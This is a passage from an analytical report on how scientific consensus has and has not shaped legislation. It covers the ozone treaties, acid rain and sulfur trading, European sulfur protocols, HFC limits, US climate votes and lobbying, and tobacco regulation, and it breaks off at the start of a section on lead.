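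In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Congress wrote a similar phase-out into the Clean Air Act that November. According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, President George H. W. Bush had proposed the legislation to deal with acid rain, urban smog and toxic emissions. Congress added the part on ozone depletion.

| Decision | What most specialists accepted | What they had not settled |
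|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans, 1978 | CFCs could destroy ozone | Whether they had destroyed any yet, and how much they would |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses | What caused the Antarctic hole, and whether ozone was falling elsewhere |
| Senate approval, March 1988 | Chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica | Whether ozone was falling elsewhere |
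| London phase-out and US statute, 1990 | CFCs caused the hole, and ozone had declined well beyond Antarctica | How large future losses would be |

### Who or what produced the Montreal Protocol?

Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree on strong controls. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, attributes their eventual agreement to an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland, the NASA scientist Robert Watson and Benedick himself among its members. The members gave information to governments and CFC manufacturers, and those in government could also shape policy directly.

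The dates fit this account, since Benedick and Watson both held influential posts when the United States began to press for deep cuts. But if the community includes officials who wanted controls, we would expect its members to push for them. Haas also has to explain why British and French officials, who could read the same research, resisted. The network may have been weaker in those countries, but he would then have to explain why their governments were less open to it.

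Karen Litfin's 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* emphasizes knowledge brokers, the people who translate research for policymakers and choose how to frame it. EPA analysts shifted the discussion from how much ozone the world would lose, on which models differed, to how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere, which could be worked out with simple arithmetic. Suppose the atmosphere holds 1,500 units of a CFC, 1 percent of it breaks down each year, and factories release another 100 units a year. Only 15 units disappear, so the total grows by 85 units a year even if emissions are frozen. Halving emissions would still leave it growing by 35 units a year, and stopping the growth would take an 85 percent cut.

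A negotiator could accept this reasoning without knowing what had caused the Antarctic hole, so Litfin's explanation also fits the dates. The reason this framing won is less clear. Opponents of controls had their own framing, and in 1987 newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favored hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty.

Edward Parson's 2003 history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives more weight to official assessments, which made it harder for governments to pick whichever study suited them. The 1986 assessment came early enough to influence the treaty, but both sides had it, and the European Community still wanted only a freeze. Sunstein quotes Parson as saying that the most important factor in the 50 percent cut was a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months. Assessment panels probably mattered more after 1987. The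 treaty required governments to review its limits in light of regular expert reports, including reports on substitutes for CFCs, and the London phase-out followed the first set.

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. The EPA made these estimates at the time, in 1985 dollars:

| | Montreal Protocol | The United States makes the same cuts alone |
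|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | $3,575 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Costs to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefits the EPA estimated came from preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The total depends heavily on the large weight the EPA gave to people who will live a century from now. In a 2008 response to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to explain such decisions.

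Even so, the figures suggest why a government might act before scientists agree. With only a 2 percent chance that the EPA was right about the benefits, the expected gain from acting alone would still have been about $27 billion, more than the cost. Scientists had to convince the administration only that the danger was plausible.

Cost-benefit analysis explains the president's position better than it explains the Senate's. The Reagan administration was divided until the Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. By Sunstein's account, senators had already voted 80–2 to ask the president to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals. They may have roughly weighed the same costs and benefits, since few people expected controls to be expensive and many feared skin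 cancer.

This explanation fits Britain less well. Britain also stood to gain from less skin cancer, but its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a major exporter of CFCs. Producers' interests seem to have mattered more there than those of the country as a whole.

Producers mattered in the United States too. Grundmann notes that five companies in four countries dominated world CFC production. The spray-can ban had hurt the American companies, which wanted the same rules for everyone and complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage. The ban, though based on a tentative hypothesis, had given part of the industry a reason to support a treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that researchers have focused too much on governments that force companies to innovate and too little on the power of the companies that control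 the technology.

DuPont's timing supports part of this argument. In 1986, after progress on substitutes, the company endorsed an international freeze, which removed a major obstacle to the talks. But the treaty went further than a freeze. On March 4, 1988, ten days before the Senate vote, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. On March 24, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel's announcement, the company said it would stop making CFCs altogether. New evidence seems to have changed DuPont's position, although the company would have been much more reluctant to give up a product it could not replace.

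Grundmann concludes in *Ozone and climate* that ambitious policies do not require a scientific consensus. The spray-can ban and the treaty did not require a consensus that CFCs had already damaged the ozone layer, but it is hard to imagine either without the narrower agreement, dating from the 1970s, that CFCs could damage it. The controls also became stricter as the evidence improved, but substitutes were improving too, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the tightening was due to the science.

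Congress held no close vote for these explanations to account for. The main disputes were within the Reagan administration and between governments, so the ozone case shows little about whether experts can persuade reluctant legislators.

### Acid rain: research and deadlock

Acid rain forms when sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which come largely from coal-fired power plants, turn into acids in the air. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to resolve the scientific uncertainties. GAO described the program's purpose as determining whether and how to control acid rain.

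The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program took ten years and cost about $500 million. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported that the program's findings would upset both sides. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, which industry had disputed. But only 4 percent of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and the researchers found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops.

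Scientists had agreed on the main point long before NAPAP finished. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that cutting sulfur dioxide emissions in eastern North America would reduce acid deposition there by roughly the same proportion. *Lessons Learned from Acid Deposition* similarly reports that people knew protecting lakes would require lower sulfur emissions but had not settled how large the cuts should be, what they would cost or how to regulate them.

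George Mitchell, a Democratic senator from Maine, recounted his attempts to pass a law in EPA Journal (1991).

| Senate bill | Cut in annual sulfur dioxide emissions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 8 million tons | The full Senate never considered it |
| 1984 | 10 million tons | It did not pass the Senate |
| 1987 | 12 million tons | Few senators would support a compromise version |
| 1989 | 10 million tons | It became law in November 1990, after changes |

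The final cut was the same size as in the 1984 bill, so six more years of research did not change the main target. Regional interests had blocked the earlier bills. Power companies in the Midwest and miners of high-sulfur coal would bear much of the cost, while the benefits would go mostly to the Northeast. Mitchell spent two months working out a deal with the president of the miners' union, but it satisfied almost nobody else. The Reagan administration also opposed controls, and Robert Byrd, the majority leader, who came from the coal state of West Virginia, kept the 1987 bill off the floor.

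### What broke the deadlock

In his 1988 campaign, Bush promised to cut acid rain by half. That November, Senate Democrats elected Mitchell to replace Byrd as majority leader. Mitchell, who had been writing acid rain bills for most of the decade, now controlled the Senate's schedule, and Bush could bring Republican votes.

Mitchell still could not find 60 votes to end debate when the bill reached the floor in January 1990. He spent a month negotiating with the administration, which insisted that the whole clean air package cost no more than about $20 billion a year. The greatest danger to the bill was Byrd's proposed amendment to help coal miners who would lose their jobs. The White House threatened to veto the bill if the amendment passed. The amendment failed 50–49, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Mitchell wins close battle*.

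The Senate passed its bill 89–11 on April 3, and the House passed its version 401–21 in May. Both chambers approved the final version in October by similar margins. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that 87 percent of Republicans voted yes in each chamber, as did 91 percent of Democrats in the Senate and 96 percent in the House. Despite these margins, the bill came close to failing in the Senate.

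Emissions trading helped hold the coalition together. The law limits total emissions and gives power plants allowances, each for one ton of sulfur dioxide. Suppose two plants must each cut 10,000 tons. The first can do so for $200 a ton and the second for $800, so the total cost is $10 million. If the first plant cuts all 20,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second for $500 each, the total cost falls to $4 million. The second plant pays $5 million instead of $8 million, and the first makes a $1 million profit.

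Allowances were also something to bargain with. At $500 each, an extra 1,000 allowances for a plant in an undecided senator's state would be worth $500,000, and total pollution would not rise if other plants got 1,000 fewer. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, describe members of Congress fighting for allowances for utilities in their districts. They consider free allowances critical to getting Midwestern power companies and their representatives to at least acquiesce.

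The idea of trading came from economists, who worked out the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, helped the White House turn it into a program. Former Bush officials told Chan and colleagues that Congress would not have accepted trading without the Fund's support, because most other environmentalists opposed it. Stavins directed a project that promoted trading in 1988, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. But trading addressed the dispute over costs that had blocked earlier bills, and more research on lakes could not have done that.

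### Why the big assessment mattered so little

NAPAP's final integrated assessment, which combined the science and the policy options, came out in 1991, after Bush had signed the law. Russell, in *NAPAP*, judges that the program's influence on the legislation was "virtually nil." Lateness is not the whole explanation, because many of the underlying findings were public by early 1990. Russell blames poor communication, too little effort to work out what the research meant for policy, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues. Bush had told Congress in February 1989 that the time for study alone had passed.

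By contrast, EPA (1999) credits NAPAP with providing the scientific basis for the law. NAPAP's earlier work may have helped people accept that power plants were responsible. But the bill passed easily even though NAPAP's finding that few lakes were acidic should have weakened the case for an expensive program. If the final assessment had arrived two years earlier, it might have helped opponents more than supporters.

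No credible estimates existed of the benefits of different targets, so lawmakers did not choose the 10-million-ton target by weighing benefits against costs. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that the White House wanted a number large enough to satisfy environmentalists and keep Bush's promise, but below the point where further cuts would become much more expensive.

Later studies put the law's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, compared with costs of no more than $2 billion. Better human health, which NAPAP had not emphasized, accounts for more than 95 percent of those benefits, because sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. Almost nobody anticipated the size of the health benefits, but Schmalensee and Stavins go too far in calling them completely unanticipated. Mitchell recalls a hearing in February 1987 at which leaders of several medical organizations recommended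 controlling acid rain on health grounds alone.

Other experts had much more influence because they answered specific questions that came up during the bargaining. Late one night, negotiators could not agree on when to require a second round of cuts in car emissions. Mitchell asked EPA staff to tell him by nine the next morning how often cities were violating air standards. The staff woke up some analysts and delivered the figures on time. The negotiators then agreed that the stricter rules would apply if more than 11 cities still violated the standards in 2001. This account comes from two EPA officials who worked on the bill and had reason to be proud of it.

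### Europe's sulfur treaties

European governments also first set a target that had little basis in detailed science. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, they promised to cut sulfur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Every country had the same target, whether its sulfur fell on sensitive forests or into the sea. Britain and Poland, both large polluters, refused to sign. West Germany had opposed such commitments until 1982, when alarm about its dying forests changed its position. At the time, scientists were still arguing about how much of that damage acid rain had caused.

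Negotiators of the next treaty, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, used a computer model called RAINS, developed at an international research institute near Vienna. The model combined each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, the paths sulfur takes through the air, and each area's critical load, which is the most acid deposition an ecosystem can absorb without long-term harm.

Negotiators decided how much improvement they wanted, and the model calculated the cheapest way to achieve it. The negotiators aimed to close 60 percent of the gap between actual deposition and critical loads. If a forest received 20 units of sulfur and could tolerate 5, the gap was 15, so deposition had to fall by 9 units, to 11.

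The model then compared the available cuts. Suppose country A can reduce emissions for $300 a ton, and 10 percent of its sulfur lands on the forest, so keeping one ton off the forest would cost $3,000. Country B pays $500 a ton, but 25 percent of its sulfur lands there, so the same protection would cost $2,000. The model would start with country B, even though its cuts cost more per ton. The American trading system had a single national market and did not account for differences in where the sulfur landed.

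The Oslo Protocol set a different limit for each country, using the RAINS model's results as a starting point. Governments still bargained over the limits. Britain, for example, agreed to an 80 percent cut but got until 2010 to complete it. Negotiators used RAINS again for the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which covered several pollutants.

The RAINS model had much more direct influence on acid rain policy than NAPAP did. Its developers worked with negotiators from an early stage, and governments supplied much of the data, which made the results harder for them to dismiss. Negotiators could also use the model to get quick answers to new questions. But many European countries were already cutting sulfur emissions for other reasons. Britain was replacing coal with natural gas, and heavy industry in Eastern Europe was collapsing. The treaties may therefore have caused only part of the reductions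 that followed. The model's users were also mostly diplomats and civil servants, so its success is not evidence that it would have persuaded a parliament.

### From CFCs to HFCs

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to a timeline from Duke University, governments added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce HFC use. By then, scientists did not seriously dispute that HFCs warm the planet.

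Congress first acted through a domestic law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which required the EPA to cut the production and use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Its main Senate sponsors were Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where companies make refrigerants. An earlier attempt had stalled in March 2020, partly over whether states could keep stricter rules. Leaders put a revised version into a large spending and pandemic relief package, which the Senate passed 92–6 and President Trump signed in December. Few members would have voted against that package because of refrigerants, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought about HFCs.

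The Senate voted separately on the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 and approved it 69–27, with 64 votes needed to pass. Twenty-one Republicans voted yes. Before the vote, senators unanimously added a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country, a status that gives it more time to comply.

Industry strongly supported both measures. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, and Honeywell sold newer refrigerants to replace HFCs. A study for trade groups predicted that joining the amendment would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs in the United States by 2027, and the US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to approve it. By 2022 the 2020 law already required American companies to meet the amendment's schedule, so ratification imposed few new costs on them. Staying out would have been risky because the amendment restricts trade in HFCs with countries that have not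 joined, starting in 2033.

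## Climate change and energy votes in the United States

Congress has restricted HFCs but has never placed similar limits on carbon dioxide, the gas most responsible for global warming. After 1990, climate scientists became steadily more certain that human activity was warming the planet, while Democrats and Republicans in Congress moved further apart on what to do about it.

### Findings and roll calls

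The IPCC's reports give a rough record of how scientific agreement grew. In 1990 the panel thought the warming so far could still be largely natural. In 1995 it saw a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged it likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and it raised that to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. By 2021 it considered human influence unequivocal.

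The Senate first took a position on limiting greenhouse gas emissions by treaty on July 25, 1997, when it passed the nonbinding Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 to 0 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). A few months later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits for industrial countries. The resolution opposed any treaty that bound industrial countries but not developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. *Vol. I, No. 4*, a newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to the treaty, reports that Senator Robert Byrd called climate change a global problem that required global action. A senator could therefore accept all the IPCC's findings and still vote for the resolution. President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate.

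Senators divided by party once they had to vote on limiting domestic emissions. The table shows yes and no votes by party, counting independents who caucused with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Measure | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCain-Lieberman emissions cap, Senate, 2003 | Failed 43–55 | 37–10 | 6–45 |
| Revised McCain-Lieberman cap, Senate, 2005 | Failed 38–60 | 32–11 | 6–49 |
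| Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill, House, 2009 | Passed 219–212 | 211–44 | 8–168 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, House, 2022 | Passed 220–207 | 220–0 | 0–207 |
| Budget law cutting clean-energy credits, House, 2025 | Passed 218–214 | 0–212 | 218–2 |

In 2003, 79 percent of the Democrats who voted supported the cap, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, a gap of 67 points. The gap was 78 points in 2009 and 100 in 2022. Some of the Democrats' later unity probably came from turnover, since the party lost 63 House seats in 2010, many of them in conservative districts.

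The last two votes exaggerate the division over climate, because both were on large budget packages. The 2022 law also covered drug prices and taxes, and the 2025 law extended President Trump's tax cuts. About a month after every Republican in Congress had opposed the 2022 law, 21 Republican senators voted for the treaty amendment on HFCs.

In 2005, more senators supported the principle of mandatory limits on emissions than voted to impose them. On June 22 the Senate adopted a resolution accepting that global warming is real and that mandatory limits are necessary. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming*, a motion to kill the resolution had failed 44–53. Only 38 senators voted for a cap that same day, so at least 15 of those who had protected the resolution did not vote for the cap. The cap's sponsors had added subsidies for nuclear power, and Salon's *While world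 burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005) reports that four Democrats who had supported the 2003 version voted no. These four disliked the subsidies and had not become more doubtful about climate science.

### Concentrated costs

A common explanation for such votes is that the costs of limiting emissions fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread across many people. Suppose a bill would cost one coal company $200 million a year and save each of 300 million people $2 a year by reducing damage from warming. The total benefit is $600 million, three times the cost. But the company has good reason to spend millions fighting the bill, while few people would call their legislator over $2. Much of the real benefit would also go to foreigners and to people not yet born, who cannot vote in American elections.

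The 2009 House vote fits this explanation. The bill would have set a falling limit on emissions and let companies trade permits, much like the sulfur dioxide program. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* reports that the 44 Democratic no votes largely reflected worries about farming and about Southern and Midwestern states that relied on coal power. The eight Republicans who voted yes came mainly from coastal states.

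The Senate never voted on the bill. Kyle Meng, an economist who has studied its failure, lists the usual explanations in emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*: the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat after Senator Edward Kennedy died, President Obama gave priority to health care, and the conservative Tea Party movement was growing. By the summer of 2010 the bill's supporters were a few votes short, and they gave up.

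Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) estimated how much the bill would change the value of each publicly listed company and compared this with the company's lobbying spending. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. They put the expected cost to society of this 13-point drop at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion.

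The 13-point figure comes from a game-theoretic model, so it depends on assumptions about how lobbying affects a bill's chances. Even if the figure is right, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing without any lobbying. Meng and Rode also suggest that sponsors could weaken the opposition by giving free permits to carefully chosen companies, as Congress did with sulfur allowances in 1990.

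### Do donations buy votes?

Oil and gas companies give more money to legislators who vote against environmental bills. Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tested whether the money or the votes came first. They used donations from 1990 to 2018 and the League of Conservation Voters' scores of how members of Congress voted on environmental issues. For each pair of consecutive elections, they checked whether a member's score predicted later donations and whether donations predicted the member's later score.

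Members' votes predicted later donations more consistently than donations predicted later votes. A voting score 10 points lower in one election cycle predicted about $1,700 more from oil and gas companies in the next, and the relationship was statistically significant in 13 of the 14 pairs of consecutive cycles. The reverse relationship was significant in only two pairs, and on average an extra $10,000 in donations predicted a later score just 0.1 points lower.

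This is good evidence that donations rarely change sitting members' positions, but it does not show that the money has no influence. If companies reliably reward such votes, members can vote with the next donation in mind. The study covers only members who stayed in office for more than one term, so it cannot show whether donations help elect people who already oppose climate bills. It also excludes spending by outside groups, which has grown since the Supreme Court removed limits on it in 2010.

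Party predicts what members of Congress say about climate policy much better than donations or local jobs do. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026), Coan, Malla and colleagues used an AI model to identify contrarian claims in climate-related passages of congressional floor speeches from 1994 to 2024. This broad category includes denying that the planet is warming, arguing that climate policies cost too much and defending fossil fuels. After they accounted for other factors, Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make such claims. A typical member's predicted chance of making one rose only from 0.77 percent with average local fossil fuel employment to 1.24 percent with very high employment.

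Economic interests may still explain more than these figures indicate. A party can adopt a position partly because its donors and energy-producing states want it, and members from other places may follow. An effect that began with economic interests will then appear in a statistical comparison as an effect of party.

### What the witnesses disagreed about

One possible explanation for the split between the parties is that Republicans heard from witnesses who disputed the science. *Where Does Political Polarization Come From* (Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld 2012) examined 71 congressional hearings on climate change from 2005 to 2008. It recorded whether each speaker, including members who gave statements, agreed or disagreed with eight claims. Two were about the science and six were about policy, such as whether Congress should regulate carbon dioxide. The study then mapped which speakers took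 the same positions. Two speakers could agree about the cause of warming but disagree about a cap on emissions.

Speakers increasingly agreed on the science during these years, but they still disagreed about which policy instrument to use and how it would affect the economy. Part of the growing agreement may be due to changes in who was invited to speak. Democrats took control of Congress in 2007, and Fisher and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Democratic Congresses hear more from mainstream scientists.

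The agreement also did not last. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation*, note that the credibility of the science became an issue again after the Tea Party's successes in 2010 and Trump's election in 2016. They applied similar methods to 1,150 testimonies from 2013 to early 2017. Polarization rose and fell, and the rises followed domestic political events, not storms or international negotiations. Leifeld and Fisher argue that politicians emphasize their differences when there is an opponent to blame. The timing fits that explanation, but a new bill or regulation also gives people a substantive reason to disagree.

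In the speeches that Coan and colleagues studied, attacks on climate science increased in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, and again in 2009, when the cap-and-trade bill was before Congress. But arguments that climate policies raise costs were far more common and made up about a third of all contrarian claims. Many of these arguments are reasonable, so the total does not measure misinformation. It does suggest that a stronger scientific consensus would not address most of the opposition's arguments.

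### When economists agree on the remedy

Legislators have also ignored experts who agreed on the remedy itself. In January 2019, prominent economists, including 27 Nobel laureates, published a statement calling for a tax on carbon dioxide emissions. The tax would rise every year, replace less efficient regulations and return all its revenue to the public in equal payments. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed. The signatures don't show what share of economists agree, but surveys have also found broad support for carbon pricing.

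They reason that a tax, like emissions trading, leads polluters to make the cheapest cuts. With a tax of $50 a ton, a factory that can avoid a ton of emissions for $30 will do so, but a subsidy for wind farms gives it no reason to.

Six months before the statement, the House had voted 229–180 for a resolution calling a carbon tax harmful to the economy. Only six Republicans voted against it. When Congress passed a major climate law in 2022, it chose subsidies, mostly tax credits for clean energy. Democrats passed the law through reconciliation, with a 51–50 vote in the Senate. The Washington Times (2022) put the climate spending at roughly $375 billion and reported that it took more than a year of talks to win over Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia.

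Subsidies have a political advantage over a carbon tax because they give wind companies, battery factories and their workers large, visible benefits while spreading the cost across taxpayers and future budgets. A carbon tax raises the price of gasoline the day it begins. The economists' statement proposed rebates to address this, but legislators evidently doubted that voters would notice the rebate as much as the price increase.

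Economists had made similar objections in 1930 to the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill, which raised taxes on thousands of imports. In a petition, 1,028 of them warned that it would increase prices and lead other countries to retaliate. The Senate approved the final version 44–42 that June, with Republicans casting 39 of the 44 yes votes, and President Hoover signed it.

The petition was late, because newspapers published it in May 1930, after both chambers had passed versions of the bill. But the economists' objections were not new, and it worked against them that a manufacturer protected by a tariff could gain a fortune while each shopper lost only a little. In 1934, after the Democrats had won control, Congress began to reverse course by letting the president negotiate lower tariffs.

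### Why the subsidies did not protect themselves

If concentrated benefits create loyal defenders, the clean-energy credits should have been hard to repeal. In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, based partly on how much of the money was going to their districts. Republicans could lose only a few votes and still pass a repeal.

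The resistance largely collapsed in May, when the House voted 215–214 for a bill that canceled or phased out most of the 2022 law's provisions. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, members treated energy as an afterthought in the debate, which was mainly about taxes and Medicaid. In June, 13 House Republicans wrote to the Senate that they were deeply concerned about some of the cuts. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries complained that all 13 had voted for the House bill, ESG Dive reports.

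Supporters of the credits won some concessions. The Rhodium Group's *Senate Reconciliation Bill Keeps Cuts to Clean Energy* reports that the Senate removed a proposed new tax on some wind and solar projects. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that wind and solar projects could still qualify for the existing credits if construction began within a year of enactment. Later projects face a much tighter deadline for starting operation. Batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy kept most of their credits. Local interests therefore influenced the law's details, but not whether members voted for it.

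Voters gave legislators little reason to resist the cuts. In a study by Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley of the political effects of the 2022 law's investments, half of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats thought green projects helped their local economies, Harvard FAS reports. But Waldman (2026), in *Study examines why Biden failed to get credit for IRA*, reports that many people had not heard of the law or did not connect it with the projects, and that they were more likely to credit their governor than President Biden. The law was also less than three years old, and many planned factories had not opened. Older subsidies with established workforces might have been harder to cut.

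### Did consensus work slowly?

Defenders of scientific consensus can reply that roll-call votes are too narrow a test. Consensus may take decades to affect policy, first by putting a problem on the agenda, then through agency rules and finally through legislation.

Some evidence supports the first step. Fisher and colleagues count 106 climate-related bills, resolutions and amendments in the Congress of 2005–2006 and 235 in the next. Congress is unlikely to have considered so many without the scientific work. But the number more than doubled when the Democrats took control, while scientific opinion changed much less over those two years.

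Agency rules are the best evidence that science can shape climate policy outside Congress. In 2007 the Supreme Court decided that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the EPA must base its decision about regulating them on whether they endanger the public. In 2009 the EPA found that they do, and this endangerment finding became the legal basis for emission limits on cars and trucks. Because an agency has to defend its reasons in court, strong evidence can influence its decisions in a way it doesn't influence Congress, where members don't have to justify their votes.

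Consensus probably also contributed to the 2022 law. Democrats probably would not have devoted $375 billion to climate change if scientists had still been divided over its cause. But the law also depended on two close Senate elections in Georgia in January 2021. If either Democrat had lost, Republicans would have controlled the Senate and the bill would almost certainly have failed, even though scientific agreement would have been just as strong. Consensus seems to have helped persuade Democrats to make climate change a priority, but Republican opposition then made the result depend on elections. Britain avoided this pattern in 2008, when it passed a climate statute with support from all its main parties.

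Policies that rest on one party's support are also easier to undo. On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding. It also repealed the greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, effective in April (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). In September it repealed part of the carbon limits for power plants.

Courts have not yet decided whether these repeals are legal. Massachusetts, California and other challengers sued in March over the endangerment finding, and that case was still pending on November 19 (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). In a separate lawsuit, environmental and health groups argue that the EPA did not follow proper procedures (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* reports that a divided appeals court upheld an order stopping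 the administration from freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants funded by the 2022 law.

Congress could settle the main question by specifying in law whether the EPA may regulate greenhouse gases. But Democrats will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster when the next Congress begins in January 2027, and President Trump could veto a bill.

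## Tobacco, lead, syringe exchange and vaccines

Cigarettes, lead, shared needles and measles, unlike carbon dioxide, mostly harm legislators' own constituents, so one might expect legislators to be more responsive to agreement among medical experts. Experts eventually agreed that all four were dangerous, and they also agreed on syringe exchange as a remedy for needle sharing and vaccines as a remedy for measles.

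### Tobacco: 45 years from report to regulation

In 1950, studies in the United States and Britain found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. By January 1964 most specialists accepted that smoking was the cause. That month a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health doctor, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the average male smoker's risk was nine to ten times that of a nonsmoker. The tobacco companies had been allowed to veto candidates for the committee, so it was hard for them to call the committee biased. The committee said the danger justified "appropriate remedial action" but did not suggest any.

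The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted first, issuing a rule in June 1964 that would have required packages and advertisements to warn of death from cancer and other diseases. The companies turned to Congress, which replaced the rule in 1965 with a law requiring a milder warning, on packages only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The law also barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969 and stopped states from requiring stronger labels. Someone counting statutes would record the 1965 law as a quick response to the experts, even though it was weaker than the rule it replaced.

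The industry had been preparing for this fight for a decade. In December 1953 the heads of the largest companies met in New York with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they told readers of more than 400 newspapers that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer, and promised to pay for research. Their research committee funded real scientists, many of whom studied other possible influences on cancer, such as heredity. Reporters then had a qualified skeptic to quote, and the companies could argue that any law should wait for more study. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, summed up the strategy in a memo: "Doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same methods, and some of the same scientists, through later disputes over acid rain, ozone and climate change.

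Manufactured doubt can succeed without persuading anyone that a product is safe. Suppose a policy would save 10,000 lives if the experts are right and none if they are wrong. A campaign that lowers a legislator's confidence in the experts from 95 to 80 percent reduces the expected benefit only from 9,500 lives to 8,000. But a legislator who thinks Congress should wait for proof may switch from yes to no. The strategy therefore works better on people who ask whether the science is settled than on people who weigh the risks.

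Doubt cannot explain all of the delay. Congress exempted tobacco from the consumer product safety law of 1972 and the toxic substances law of 1976, although few members can have believed by then that smoking was harmless. Members from tobacco-growing states held powerful committee posts, and their colleagues could argue that smokers had chosen the risk.

That argument did not cover people who breathed other people's smoke. Minnesota restricted smoking in most indoor public places in 1975, before there was good evidence that secondhand smoke causes cancer, and hundreds of cities and counties passed their own limits over the next two decades. In 1981 a large Japanese study found more lung cancer among nonsmoking women whose husbands smoked, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. In July 1987 the House voted 198–193 to ban smoking on short domestic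 flights. The margin was small enough that the new evidence could have decided the vote, but flight attendants and nonsmokers' groups had also lobbied hard.

City councils were harder for the industry to control than Congress because there were so many of them and few of their members relied on tobacco money. The companies responded by asking state legislatures for weak statewide laws that would override stricter local ones.

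Lawsuits also produced restrictions that Congress had not passed. In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Leaked documents showed that company scientists had privately accepted much of the evidence their employers disputed. A Senate bill to impose a national settlement failed in June 1998 when 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed. That November, the companies reached an agreement with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and close their research council.

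The FDA claimed power over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted it in 2009, in a bill that passed the Senate 79–17. The law lets the FDA regulate the contents and marketing of cigarettes, but not ban them or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill, while its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the company's lead. By 2009 the share of adults who smoked had fallen to 21 percent, from about 42 percent in 1965.

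### Lead: agencies did most of the work

Doctors knew lead was poisonous long before anyone added it to gasoline. In 1904 an Australian doctor traced cases of childhood lead poisoning to house paint. A 1921 international convention, which the United States never joined, restricted white lead in interior painting.

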